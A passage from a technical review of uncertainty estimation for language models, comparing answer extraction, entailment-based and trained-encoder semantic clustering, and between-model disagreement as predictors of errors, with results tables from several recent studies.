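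The true standard errors may be larger. With 200 questions, an accuracy can be any multiple of 0.005, but every accuracy that Sun, Wu and colleagues report for a single model, and for the two ensembles before any abstention, is a multiple of 0.025, as it would be with 40 questions. If the sample was that small, the standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.07. The AUROCs also suggest noise. Mean semantic entropy and the within-model term are the same quantity when the models have equal weights, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.004 in one column and 0.014 in the other.

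The rise from 0.683 to 0.772 also doesn't show how much adding a third model helped. The share of right answers fell from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the two scores measure how well errors were predicted in different sets of answers.

Sun, Wu and colleagues also report that their KL term, which is a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, works better than a "JS" variant that they define only in words. They report accuracy gains of 39.0% with KL and 27.5% with the JS variant when each is used in a procedure that reweights the models. As written, however, the procedure moves all of each model's probability to its most likely cluster and then multiplies every weight by one. It returns the same distributions and weights for every divergence, so the reported gains are weak evidence for preferring KL.

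### How extraction works

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, extraction usually starts with regular expressions, patterns that a program searches for in a text. *ABCD* (2026) uses four on multiple-choice questions. The program looks for "answer is", then "Answer:", then the wording of one of the options, and finally falls back on the last sentence. If a pattern occurs more than once, the program takes the last occurrence. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) is stricter on such questions and accepts a match only if there are no others.

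The program then normalises the extracted answer, which may mean converting letters to lower case, removing spaces and standardising mathematical notation. *Probing Memes in LLMs* passes mathematical answers to Math-Verify, a tool that parses them as algebra, so that a fraction and the equivalent decimal can count as equal.

Answers to open questions have no fixed position or format, so a language model usually extracts them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give full instructions for this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They show Qwen3-14B-Instruct the question and one response, and ask for only the core answer. The model must expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits, put dates in the form 1990-08-01 and reduce "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". It must not correct a wrong answer or infer missing information. If the response doesn't address the question, the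 model returns the response unchanged.

The last step merges different forms of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same model a question and two extracted answers, and ask whether the answers agree. This catches aliases that normalisation misses, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". A short answer such as "London" is ambiguous by itself, so *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reattaches the question to each answer before comparing embeddings. Stripping units makes "5 km" and "5 miles" equal, while keeping them without conversion separates "5 km" from "5,000 m".

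Open questions still need a comparison rule after extraction, but the rule then compares short texts in a similar form. A better rule might handle the full responses, but entailment models often classify answers that state the same fact as different.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a collapsing function $B$, which assigns each response $z$ to a question $x$ to one of a finite number of classes. Applying it turns a model's distribution over texts, $p(z \mid x)$, into a distribution over answers:

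$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\, B(x,z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

The probability of the answer "Paris" is then the sum of the probabilities of all texts that $B$ reduces to "Paris". If two models have the same $\pi_x$, their between-model disagreement is zero, even if they write differently. We can apply the same $B$ to every model and enter the resulting distributions directly into the formula for CoE.

Between-model disagreement can still be informative when only the extracted answers are compared. *CUSP* tested combinations of three vision-language models on multiple-choice questions, where simple parsing finds the chosen option. Across 20 combinations of commercial models, from a pool that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreement predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, higher than the entropy of the pooled answers or of a majority vote. Disagreement was less useful for small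 models, where its AUROC fell from 0.709 with two models to 0.588 with eight.

### What tuning changes besides style

Nakkiran and colleagues provide evidence that tuning changes a model's distribution over extracted answers, not just its style. For each question, they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and applied $B$ to each. They took the most common answer as the model's prediction and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence. A model calibrated in this sense is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

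They ran over 650 such evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test factual knowledge. They used prompts with five worked examples to elicit a single word or phrase, a complete sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. For the sentence prompts in mathematics, they varied the structure of the examples so that the models would phrase the same answer differently.

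Nearly all base models were well calibrated with both short answers and full sentences, which suggests that extraction worked despite the change in wording. Many tuned models were miscalibrated even after extraction, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had DPO was much worse calibrated.

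The researchers attribute this to the objective of each kind of training. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Its loss would fall if it gave less probability to every wording of its favoured answer. Pretraining should make this correction if the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. Where an add-on predicted these answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Preference tuning instead maximises a reward, which doesn't require confidence to match accuracy.

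Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident in mathematics, because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on one of the mathematics datasets and overconfident on the other.

Overconfidence can turn within-model variation into between-model disagreement. Suppose one model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.4, and another gives the reverse. Between-model disagreement is only 0.020. If tuning raises the probability of each model's favoured answer to 0.95, disagreement rises to 0.495, although neither model has learned anything new. The total of within-model variation and between-model disagreement stays at 0.693. Extraction can't correct this, because the change is in the distribution over answers, not in the wording. Nakkiran and colleagues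 studied each model separately, so they didn't measure how often this happens between real models.

### When the extractor makes mistakes

An extractor that fails more often on some models than on others can reintroduce the error it was meant to remove. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 tuned models on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then searched for that line with regular expressions. On open mathematics problems, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses didn't follow the required format, compared with about 20% for Qwen-3 32B.

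Suppose two models with these failure rates always give the same right answer, and the program puts all unreadable responses in one class. It classes 40% of the first model's responses as the right answer and 60% as unreadable, compared with 80% and 20% for the second. Measured within-model variation is 0.587 and between-model disagreement is 0.086, although both should be zero. If one model's responses to a question are always unreadable and the other's never are, measured disagreement is 0.693. Discarding unreadable responses would avoid both errors but leave fewer samples, possibly with a different mix of answers.

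An extractor may also need to shorten the answer it finds. Gemma-3 models almost always followed the format when answering questions about a passage, yet the automatic score understated the accuracy of the three larger models by 28 to 31 percentage points. Much of this gap came from wordy final answers that didn't match the reference closely enough. If an extractor kept such answers whole, differences in length would still affect the comparison.

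Language models are more reliable than regular expressions at judging answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested several methods against a large model's labels, which agreed with human judgments 97.5% of the time. The table shows how often three of the methods matched those labels. The third is a small classifier with 210 million parameters that the researchers trained for this task.

| Task | Regular expressions | Qwen-3 14B | Trained classifier |
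|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) | 67.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |

The second and third methods compare a response with a known correct answer, which isn't available when calculating an uncertainty score. Another model's response could replace the correct answer, but the researchers didn't test this.

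*LogicSkills* (2026) provides more direct evidence on extraction by a language model. A check of 100 responses to logic problems found one clearly wrong extraction and one doubtful one, an accuracy of 98–99%. In the clear error, a model revised part of its answer midway through the response and the extractor missed the change. One error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The human reviewer saw only the five cases that an initial check had flagged and ten others, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

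### Refusals, multiple answers and tasks without a short answer

A refusal has no answer to extract. Nakkiran and colleagues instruct the extractor to return it unchanged, so its wording goes into the comparison. *Probing Memes in LLMs* has a separate class for questions that a model did not attempt, though it uses this class to score accuracy, not disagreement. Putting all refusals in one class would prevent differently worded refusals from counting as disagreement. But if every model always refused, the uncertainty score would be zero, as it is for a unanimous answer. A system would need to report refusals separately to avoid treating such a question as settled.

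Some responses contain several answers because the question has several meanings. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the race?", which doesn't say which race. A careful response might name the winners of two races. If an extractor keeps only one name, two correct models can appear to disagree. If it keeps the whole list, a model that names both winners differs from a model that names one.

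One solution is to separate the possible meanings before comparing the models. Vashurin and colleagues generate several clarified versions $z$ of a question and collect answers to each. If $q_{z,\theta}$ is model $\theta$'s distribution over answers to version $z$, $q_\theta$ is its average over versions and $q$ is the average over models as well, then

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}[H(q_{z,\theta})] + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{z,\theta} \,\|\, q_\theta)] + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q)]$$

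The first term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, the second is how much the answer depends on the meaning, and the third is the disagreement between models.

They tested whether these terms could identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, where 1,141 of the 1,971 questions are ambiguous. For an ensemble of different models, the second term had an AUROC of 0.602, while ordinary between-model disagreement, measured without clarifications, had 0.454. The models thus disagreed slightly less on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, so different readings of the questions were probably not a major source of disagreement there. By contrast, on 1,000 questions that each came in an intact and a damaged version, between-model disagreement identified the damaged versions with an AUROC of 0.711, and the second term did so with 0.787.

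Other tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay or a summary, have no short answer, so someone has to decide which of the response's many claims should count. The collapsing function can be any rule that sorts responses into classes, so it doesn't have to produce a short text. For example, Wei and colleagues compared programs by running them, which ignores variable names and comments. Essays have no comparable test, and reducing one to its main conclusion would hide disagreement about everything else. Even for factual questions, a short answer omits hedges such as "probably", which may reflect the model's confidence.

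### Asking for short answers instead

A simpler approach is to ask every model for a short answer. This takes less compute than generating long responses and running an extractor on each. But the instruction can change the answer as well as its form.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested this on 115 problems that smaller models had answered correctly more often than larger ones. Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and four with 32 to 405 billion answered the problems first with no length limit and then with one, such as 50 words for mathematics. The limit raised the larger models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the smaller models' accuracy from 84.4% to 81.3%, which reduced the gap between the groups from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8. With a prompt that asked for only the final answer, the gap shrank to 7.8 points.

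Hakim concludes that larger models make mistakes by elaborating too much, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary questions. The problems tested were 7.7% of a set of 1,485, chosen because the larger models had done badly on them, so some improvement on a second attempt was likely. Some of the gain may also come from scoring, because a program had to find the answer in each response, which is easier when the response is short. The effect also varied by task. On school mathematics, a 13.1-point advantage for the smaller models became a 7.7-point advantage for the larger ones, while on yes-or-no questions about a passage the gap hardly changed.

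If a length limit changes one model's answer and not another's, it changes how much they really disagree. A drop in measured disagreement could then mean that style had been inflating the score, or that one model had switched to a different answer. Extraction avoids this ambiguity because it leaves the original response untouched. The score also applies to the response the user reads, rather than to a shorter one written under different instructions.

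Prompting also doesn't standardise style completely. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned step by step in mathematics even when the prompt asked for a single word or phrase. The researchers excluded responses with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. Models also remained easy to identify when Sun, Yin and colleagues asked for short answers.

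A compromise is to let each model write freely and ask only for a final line in a fixed format. The model can then reason at its usual length, and a program can read the answer without a second language model. But when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used this kind of prompt, most of Llama-3 70B's responses to open mathematics problems were in the wrong format.

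## The case for comparing meanings better

Answer extraction simplifies the answers so that an ordinary comparison will work. The alternative is to keep the full answers and improve the comparison. Kuhn and colleagues invented semantic clustering so that differences in wording would not count as uncertainty. On this view, if style still raises the score, the comparison rule is flawed, and a better rule would correct the score without discarding most of each answer.

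Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, make this argument in detail. They write an uncertainty score as $U = F(S)$, where $S$ is a table comparing every pair of answers and $F$ is the formula that reduces the table to one number. In semantic entropy, for example, $F$ covers both the clustering and the entropy. Researchers have proposed many versions of $F$ but have usually filled in the table with a model built for another purpose. Hoche and colleagues argue that these borrowed comparison rules are the main source of error. They acknowledge that earlier work found little benefit in switching from one borrowed rule to another, but they say this is because none of the rules was suitable.

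### Clustering by two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues sort a set of answers by meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other (mutual entailment).

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. Attach the question to both answers, then ask the entailment model whether the first text entails the second and whether the second entails the first.
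3. If the model says yes in both directions, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster qualifies, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer is in a cluster.

The entailment test includes the question because a short answer may not be a statement without it. "Paris" alone can't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

Comparing each answer with only one member of a cluster saves time, and it is valid if equivalence is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's decisions aren't always transitive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can then depend on the order of the answers, though they noticed no problem in practice.

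Their entailment model was a version of DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, trained on pairs of sentences written by people. Farquhar and colleagues kept the procedure but mostly used GPT-3.5 as the entailment model. They gave it the question and two possible answers and asked whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Both groups say that researchers can usually set aside disputes about what meaning is when they are considering a specific model and use, but that comparing very different models requires care.

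### Why a longer answer can form its own cluster

Suppose two models are asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One always replies "Charles Darwin" and the other always replies "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859". The second reply entails the first, but the first gives no date, so it doesn't entail the second. Two-way entailment therefore puts the replies in separate clusters, and measured between-model disagreement is at its maximum of 0.693, although both models name the same author.

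The entailment model is right that the two replies differ in meaning, because the longer one contains more information. But both give the same answer to the question, which is what matters for an uncertainty score. Hoche and colleagues call this relation factual equivalence.

Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. GPT-3.5 put the year and the full date in separate groups, which gives an entropy of 0.637 for these three samples. Farquhar and colleagues think the distinction probably does not matter for this question but would in some contexts.

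One remedy is a looser test. When Farquhar and colleagues compared individual claims from longer texts, they counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The two Darwin replies pass this test, as do the two dates. But the looser relation isn't transitive. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998", which contradict each other. If the clustering procedure starts with "1998", both full dates join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If it starts with "1 October 1998", the other full date starts a second cluster. A vague answer from one model could therefore hide a contradiction between precise answers from two others.

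### Tests of ready-made comparison rules

Hoche and colleagues built four sets of answer pairs to show where common comparison rules fail. Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers to questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google searches. Three of the sets contain 1,000 pairs each and the fourth contains 491.

The first set pairs the shortest and longest correct answers from 20 drawn for each question. The second pairs a correct full-sentence answer with the dataset's reference answer, usually a bare name. In both sets the two answers agree. The third pairs a correct answer with a copy in which a language model changed the key fact, for instance replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. The fourth pairs a correct and an incorrect answer that end in the same four words. The table shows the average score each rule gave. The last column is the trained rule that Hoche and colleagues propose.

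| Pair of answers | Do they agree? | Ready-made rule | Its score | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.291 | 0.801 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment model | 0.265 | 0.574 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.362 | 0.574 |
| Correct answer and copy with one fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
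| Correct and incorrect answers with the same ending | No | Llama's internal representation | 0.869 | 0.350 |

The entailment model's score is the average of its entailment probabilities in the two directions. If it always gave a probability of 1 that the longer answer entails the shorter, and 0 for the reverse, the first score would be 0.5. The actual score was 0.291, so the average probability from longer to shorter was at most twice that, or 0.58. The extra facts in the longer answer are therefore only part of the problem, and the model also often misses an entailment that holds. Hoche and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained on well-formed sentences written by people, not the fragments and chatty replies that language models produce.

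The sentence encoder, which scores two answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, makes a different kind of mistake. Contradictory answers in nearly identical wording scored 0.91, while matching answers in different forms scored only 0.362, so for these pairs form affected the score more than the fact did. Relying on this score can hide real disagreement between models that write alike and create false disagreement between models that write differently.

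*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) nevertheless recommends sentence encoders over entailment models, which it considers too strict. In one of its examples, two responses both correctly describe what happens when ice is heated, but the entailment model separates them because they present the information in a different order. The paper proposes using the average cosine similarity of all the responses instead.

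Results on predicting errors give this approach some support. In the main experiments by Hoche and colleagues, a score based on the untrained sentence encoder had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy with an entailment model, though the two scores also use different formulas for $F$. An encoder can give every pair of answers a high similarity and still be useful if it gives somewhat lower values when the answers conflict.

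*Embedding Semantic Entropy* gives further evidence for encoders. Compared with entailment clustering and several other methods, clustering by embeddings had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the prompt asked for answers that were as brief as possible, so they contained little besides the fact for an encoder to compare. The researchers also tuned the clustering thresholds separately for each combination, using questions with known answers.

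### A rule trained to recognise the same answer

To train a better rule, Hoche and colleagues needed pairs of answers known to agree or disagree. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong against the reference answer. If a question has only one right answer, two right answers must agree, and a right and a wrong answer must disagree. This gave them training pairs without anyone having to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. They used the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one.

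The rule is a sentence encoder that reads the question together with one answer. Each training example consists of a right answer $a$, a second right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$ to the same question. With $s$ as the cosine similarity of two embeddings, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

This loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between the right and wrong answers by at least 0.2. For example, if $s(a,p)$ is 0.8 and $s(a,n)$ is 0.7, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two similarities further apart.

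The wrong answer usually shares its topic and much of its wording with the right one, so the encoder has to rely on the factual difference between them. When Hoche and colleagues took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the average AUROC of one score fell from 0.759 to 0.705. Without any wrong answers, it was 0.650, lower than the untrained encoder's 0.679.

They then tested the rule on six other models, three that answer written questions and three that answer questions about images. Each model answered questions from three datasets, which makes 18 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers drew 20 answers to each question and did not limit their length. For semantic entropy, they put two answers in the same cluster if their similarity was above 0.5. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with each rule, averaged over the three models that answered each dataset.

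| Dataset | Entailment model | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.726 |

Across seven uncertainty scores and 18 combinations, the trained rule improved 120 of 126 results. One of the scores, which accounts for 18 results and three of the six failures, doesn't compare answers. It averages the model's uncertainty about each token and uses the encoder only to weight the tokens. For the six scores that do compare answers, the rule improved 105 of 108 results.

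Entailment clustering did unusually badly in this experiment. It was no better than chance on WebQuestions and averaged 0.577 on TriviaQA. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, where models were told to answer briefly, it reached 0.791 on TriviaQA with Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.784 with Llama-2-7B. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with entailment working on short answers and failing when length varies freely. If so, the trained rule would offer less improvement where prompts already keep answers short.

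Most of the improvement seems to come from the training. The same encoder, used in the same formula, scored 0.679 before training and 0.759 after. Training and testing without the question gave 0.742, so including the question adds only a little. Five other encoders scored between 0.750 and 0.759 after the same training.

Training never presents two wrong answers as a matching pair, so the encoder may have learned to group right answers without learning to group identical wrong ones. Hoche and colleagues argue that it learns agreement in general, and give an example in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.980. But those sentences contain the same words in a different order, so they are weak evidence that the encoder can match identical mistakes written in different styles. Such cases matter for measuring disagreement between models, because two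 models that make the same mistake should count as agreeing.

### How well clusters match human judgement

Error prediction tests a comparison rule only indirectly, since a score can predict errors for reasons unrelated to style. Comparing the rule's decisions with a person's is a more direct test. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets and found that two-way entailment was correct on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples. The samples came from OPT, a base model, and TriviaQA answers are mostly single words or short phrases. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical, and accuracy on 100 labelled decisions fell to 61%.

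McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a similar check on a tuned model. They used GPT-4-turbo to generate questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a continent, and a person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions. They drew 100 responses from GPT-4o-mini to each of the remaining 131 questions, and one person sorted the responses by meaning. When the responses to a question had several meanings, an entailment model matched this person's judgment on about 85% of pairs of responses, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge entailment, matched it on about 84%. When all the responses meant the same, the figures were 89% and 80%. Clustering by embeddings did no better than the entailment model on this measure at any setting they tried, but some settings did better on two other measures of how well the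 clusters matched the person's.

When all the responses mean the same thing, every error is a false split, so the entailment model separated 11% of matching pairs and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%. If the false splits on a question all come from one extra cluster, that cluster would hold about 6 of the 100 responses at the 11% rate, giving an entropy of 0.23, and about 11 responses at the 20% rate, giving an entropy of 0.35. The correct entropy is zero. McCabe and colleagues point out that false splits raise semantic entropy, while small samples lower it by missing rare meanings. The two errors can partly cancel, so an entropy that looks accurate on average doesn't guarantee accurate clusters.

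A general language model did no better than a small classifier, perhaps partly because of the prompt, which McCabe and colleagues took from Farquhar and colleagues. That prompt is about entailment, so a model that followed it exactly would still separate the two Darwin replies. Researchers can instead ask a model directly whether two answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues did this when grading answers, asking GPT-4 whether a proposed answer meant the same as the expected one "within the context of the question". Nakkiran and colleagues also ask a language model whether two answers agree, but only after extraction. Hoche and colleagues did not test a language model as a comparison rule, so their results don't show whether a direct prompt would work as well as special training.

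One reason to prefer an encoder is speed. An encoder processes each answer once, whereas a rule that reads two answers together has to process every pair. With 20 answers per question, the entailment model took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to compare every pair, and the trained encoder took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. Pooling 20 answers from each of three models would raise the number of pairs from 190 to 1,770, but the number of answers to encode only from 20 to 60.

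### Applying the results to several models

Hoche and colleagues compared each model's answers only with that same model's other answers, so we can only infer that their rule would also reduce false disagreement between models. One reason to expect this is that the rule was learned from Llama's answers alone and still worked for six other models, so it doesn't depend on one model's style. Another is that their pairs of shortest and longest answers resemble pairs of answers from different models. Within one model, these pairs are the extremes of 20 samples. But if one model habitually answers in a word and another in a paragraph, every pair of answers from the two models combines a short answer with a long one.

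The diagnostic scores can give a rough idea of the effect on Hamidieh and colleagues' score, which is the gap between similarity within a model and similarity across models. Suppose two models each repeat a single text, so similarity within each model is 1. The table shows what the gap would be if similarity across models equalled the averages Hoche and colleagues measured.

| Case | Encoder before training | After training |
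|---|---|---|
| Same answer, one in a sentence and one as a bare name | 0.638 | 0.426 |
| Contradictory answers in nearly the same wording | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Before training, models that agree score seven times higher on disagreement than models that contradict each other. After training, the models that contradict each other score higher, but only slightly, and the models that agree still get a substantial disagreement score.

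The clustering threshold raises a related problem. Hoche and colleagues set it at 0.5, but when they tried other values on a version of semantic entropy that counts answers, the average AUROC rose from 0.724 at 0.5 to 0.751 at 0.7. A full sentence and a bare name have an average similarity of 0.574, so a threshold of 0.7 would typically separate them. A threshold that works well for answers from a single model, which tend to share a form, could therefore split answers from several models by style.

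*Embedding Semantic Entropy* also suggests that no single threshold suits every model. Its method rejects any grouping in which a cluster is too spread out, and the best limit on this spread averaged 0.11 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Pooling answers from both models would require a single limit, which would be too loose for Falcon or too strict for Llama.

Training the encoder on answers from several models might help, since the same fact would then appear in different styles. But if the right answers came mostly from a strong model and the wrong ones from a weak model, the encoder could meet the training objective by learning to tell the two models' styles apart. Comparing each right answer with a wrong answer from the same model and a right answer from a different one would prevent this.

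### Comparing long responses claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace, disagree on the profession, and each include details that the other omits. A single judgment about whether they mean the same thing is not very useful, so researchers split such responses into claims. Farquhar and colleagues do this in five steps.

1. A language model lists the separate factual claims in the response.
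2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and calculates the semantic entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the uncertainty score for the claim.

Asking a specific question about each claim keeps the model's answers on the same subject. Having the model rewrite each sentence of its response several times would be simpler, but one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession, which would count as disagreement even if the model could give both correctly. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim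 was likely to be true. The researchers say the main source of errors was the question-writing step, because the questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

This method largely avoids comparing long texts. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short answers because it otherwise gave long, heavily hedged ones, so their clustering works on short texts, much as it would after extraction. One could ask several models the same questions and compare their answers, but this experiment used only GPT-4.

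In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) keep the sampled responses at full length. They split one response into claims, draw further responses to the same prompt and link each claim to every response that entails it. A claim that many responses support gets a low uncertainty score. A response only has to entail the claim, not the reverse, so it can support the claim no matter how much extra material it contains.

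If the further responses came from other models, length could still affect the result. A short biography entails fewer claims than a long one. A correct detail in one model's long response would therefore get little support from models that write briefly, even though none of them contradicts it. Counting only contradictions would avoid this error, but a false claim that no other model mentions would then look undisputed.

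### How a trained rule differs from extraction

A perfect comparison rule and a perfect extractor would give the same clusters and the same uncertainty score. A consistent comparison rule can serve as the collapsing function $B$ of Nakkiran and colleagues, and any extractor defines a comparison rule under which two responses agree if their extracted answers match.

The encoder trained by Hoche and colleagues also seems to do a kind of extraction. It weights each token's contribution to the embedding. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the largest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. The training data did not mark where the answer was, so the encoder learned this from whole answers. The other tokens still have some weight, which may be why a sentence and a bare name that give the same answer score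 well below 1.

Extractors and encoders fail in different ways. An extractor returns a short text that a person can check, and a mistake on one response leaves the others in their correct classes. An encoder returns a list of numbers, and someone has to choose a similarity threshold for grouping responses into clusters. Similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. But an encoder doesn't need responses to follow a format, so it can handle those that a program can't read when it searches for a final answer line. Hoche and colleagues did not compare their rule with extraction on the same responses, so it is unclear which makes fewer mistakes.

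Training a rule this way also shares a limitation with extraction, because it assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. That is false for questions like those of McCabe and colleagues, where "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct names of a continent. Training on such questions would teach the encoder to treat different answers as the same. Two-way entailment doesn't need this assumption and would count "Asia" and "Africa" as different answers.

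## The case for using disagreement as measured

Extraction and trained comparison rules take extra work and introduce errors, and a third view is that neither may be necessary. An uncertainty score is useful if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, and disagreement between full answers already detects some confident errors, meaning wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. On this view, style is noise that is tolerable as long as it affects the score less than factual disagreement does.

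The main evidence comes from Hamidieh and colleagues, who compared full answers without extracting anything. They found that adding between-model disagreement to within-model variation improved the average prediction of errors on all ten tasks they tried.

### Five models and ten tasks

They begin with an imaginary ideal model, whose answers follow the true distribution of answers to a question. A real model's epistemic uncertainty is how far its answers are from the ideal model's. Since nobody has an ideal model, they replace it with an average over other plausible models. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be answers from the reference model, whose uncertainty they want to know, and let $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ be answers from comparison model $i$, one of $m$. The epistemic term is

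$$EU = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\big(r_k, q^{(i)}_j\big)$$

This is the sample form of the gap between similarity within models and similarity across models. Total uncertainty is one minus the similarity across models. The appendix defines $s$ as the cosine similarity of embeddings from sentence-T5-xl, a ready-made sentence encoder. Hoche and colleagues found that wording could affect a similarity measure of this kind more than the stated fact did.

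As printed, the first sum also compares each answer with itself. With two answers per model, two of the four pairs are self-comparisons, so two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give an average of 0.9. The epistemic term then keeps about half of the within-model variation it is meant to subtract. Total uncertainty is unaffected because it doesn't use the first sum.

The five models were Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned and each from a different company. Each served in turn as the reference model. Total uncertainty used two answers from each model, while within-model variation used ten answers from the reference model, so both scores required ten answers per question.

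Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether each reference model's first answer was correct by comparing it with the dataset's reference answers and scoring it from 0 to 1. Answers scoring above 0.5 counted as correct, except in translation and summarisation, where the threshold was 0.9. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the judge's on 98 of 100 answers, and in a manual check of 100 answers, the manual verdicts differed from the judge's on fewer than 6%.

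### What disagreement added

The table shows the AUROC of each score, averaged over the five reference models.

| Task | Within-model variation | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summarisation) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
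| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Total uncertainty did better than within-model variation in 42 of 50 combinations of model and task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation. The translation figure averages results for individual models, which are contradicted by values below 0.4 in another table in the same paper.

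The method also helped with commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although 0.58 is still close to chance.

More samples from one model did not substitute for answers from other models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 answers from the reference model gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model. One answer from each of the five models gave between 0.84 and 0.93.

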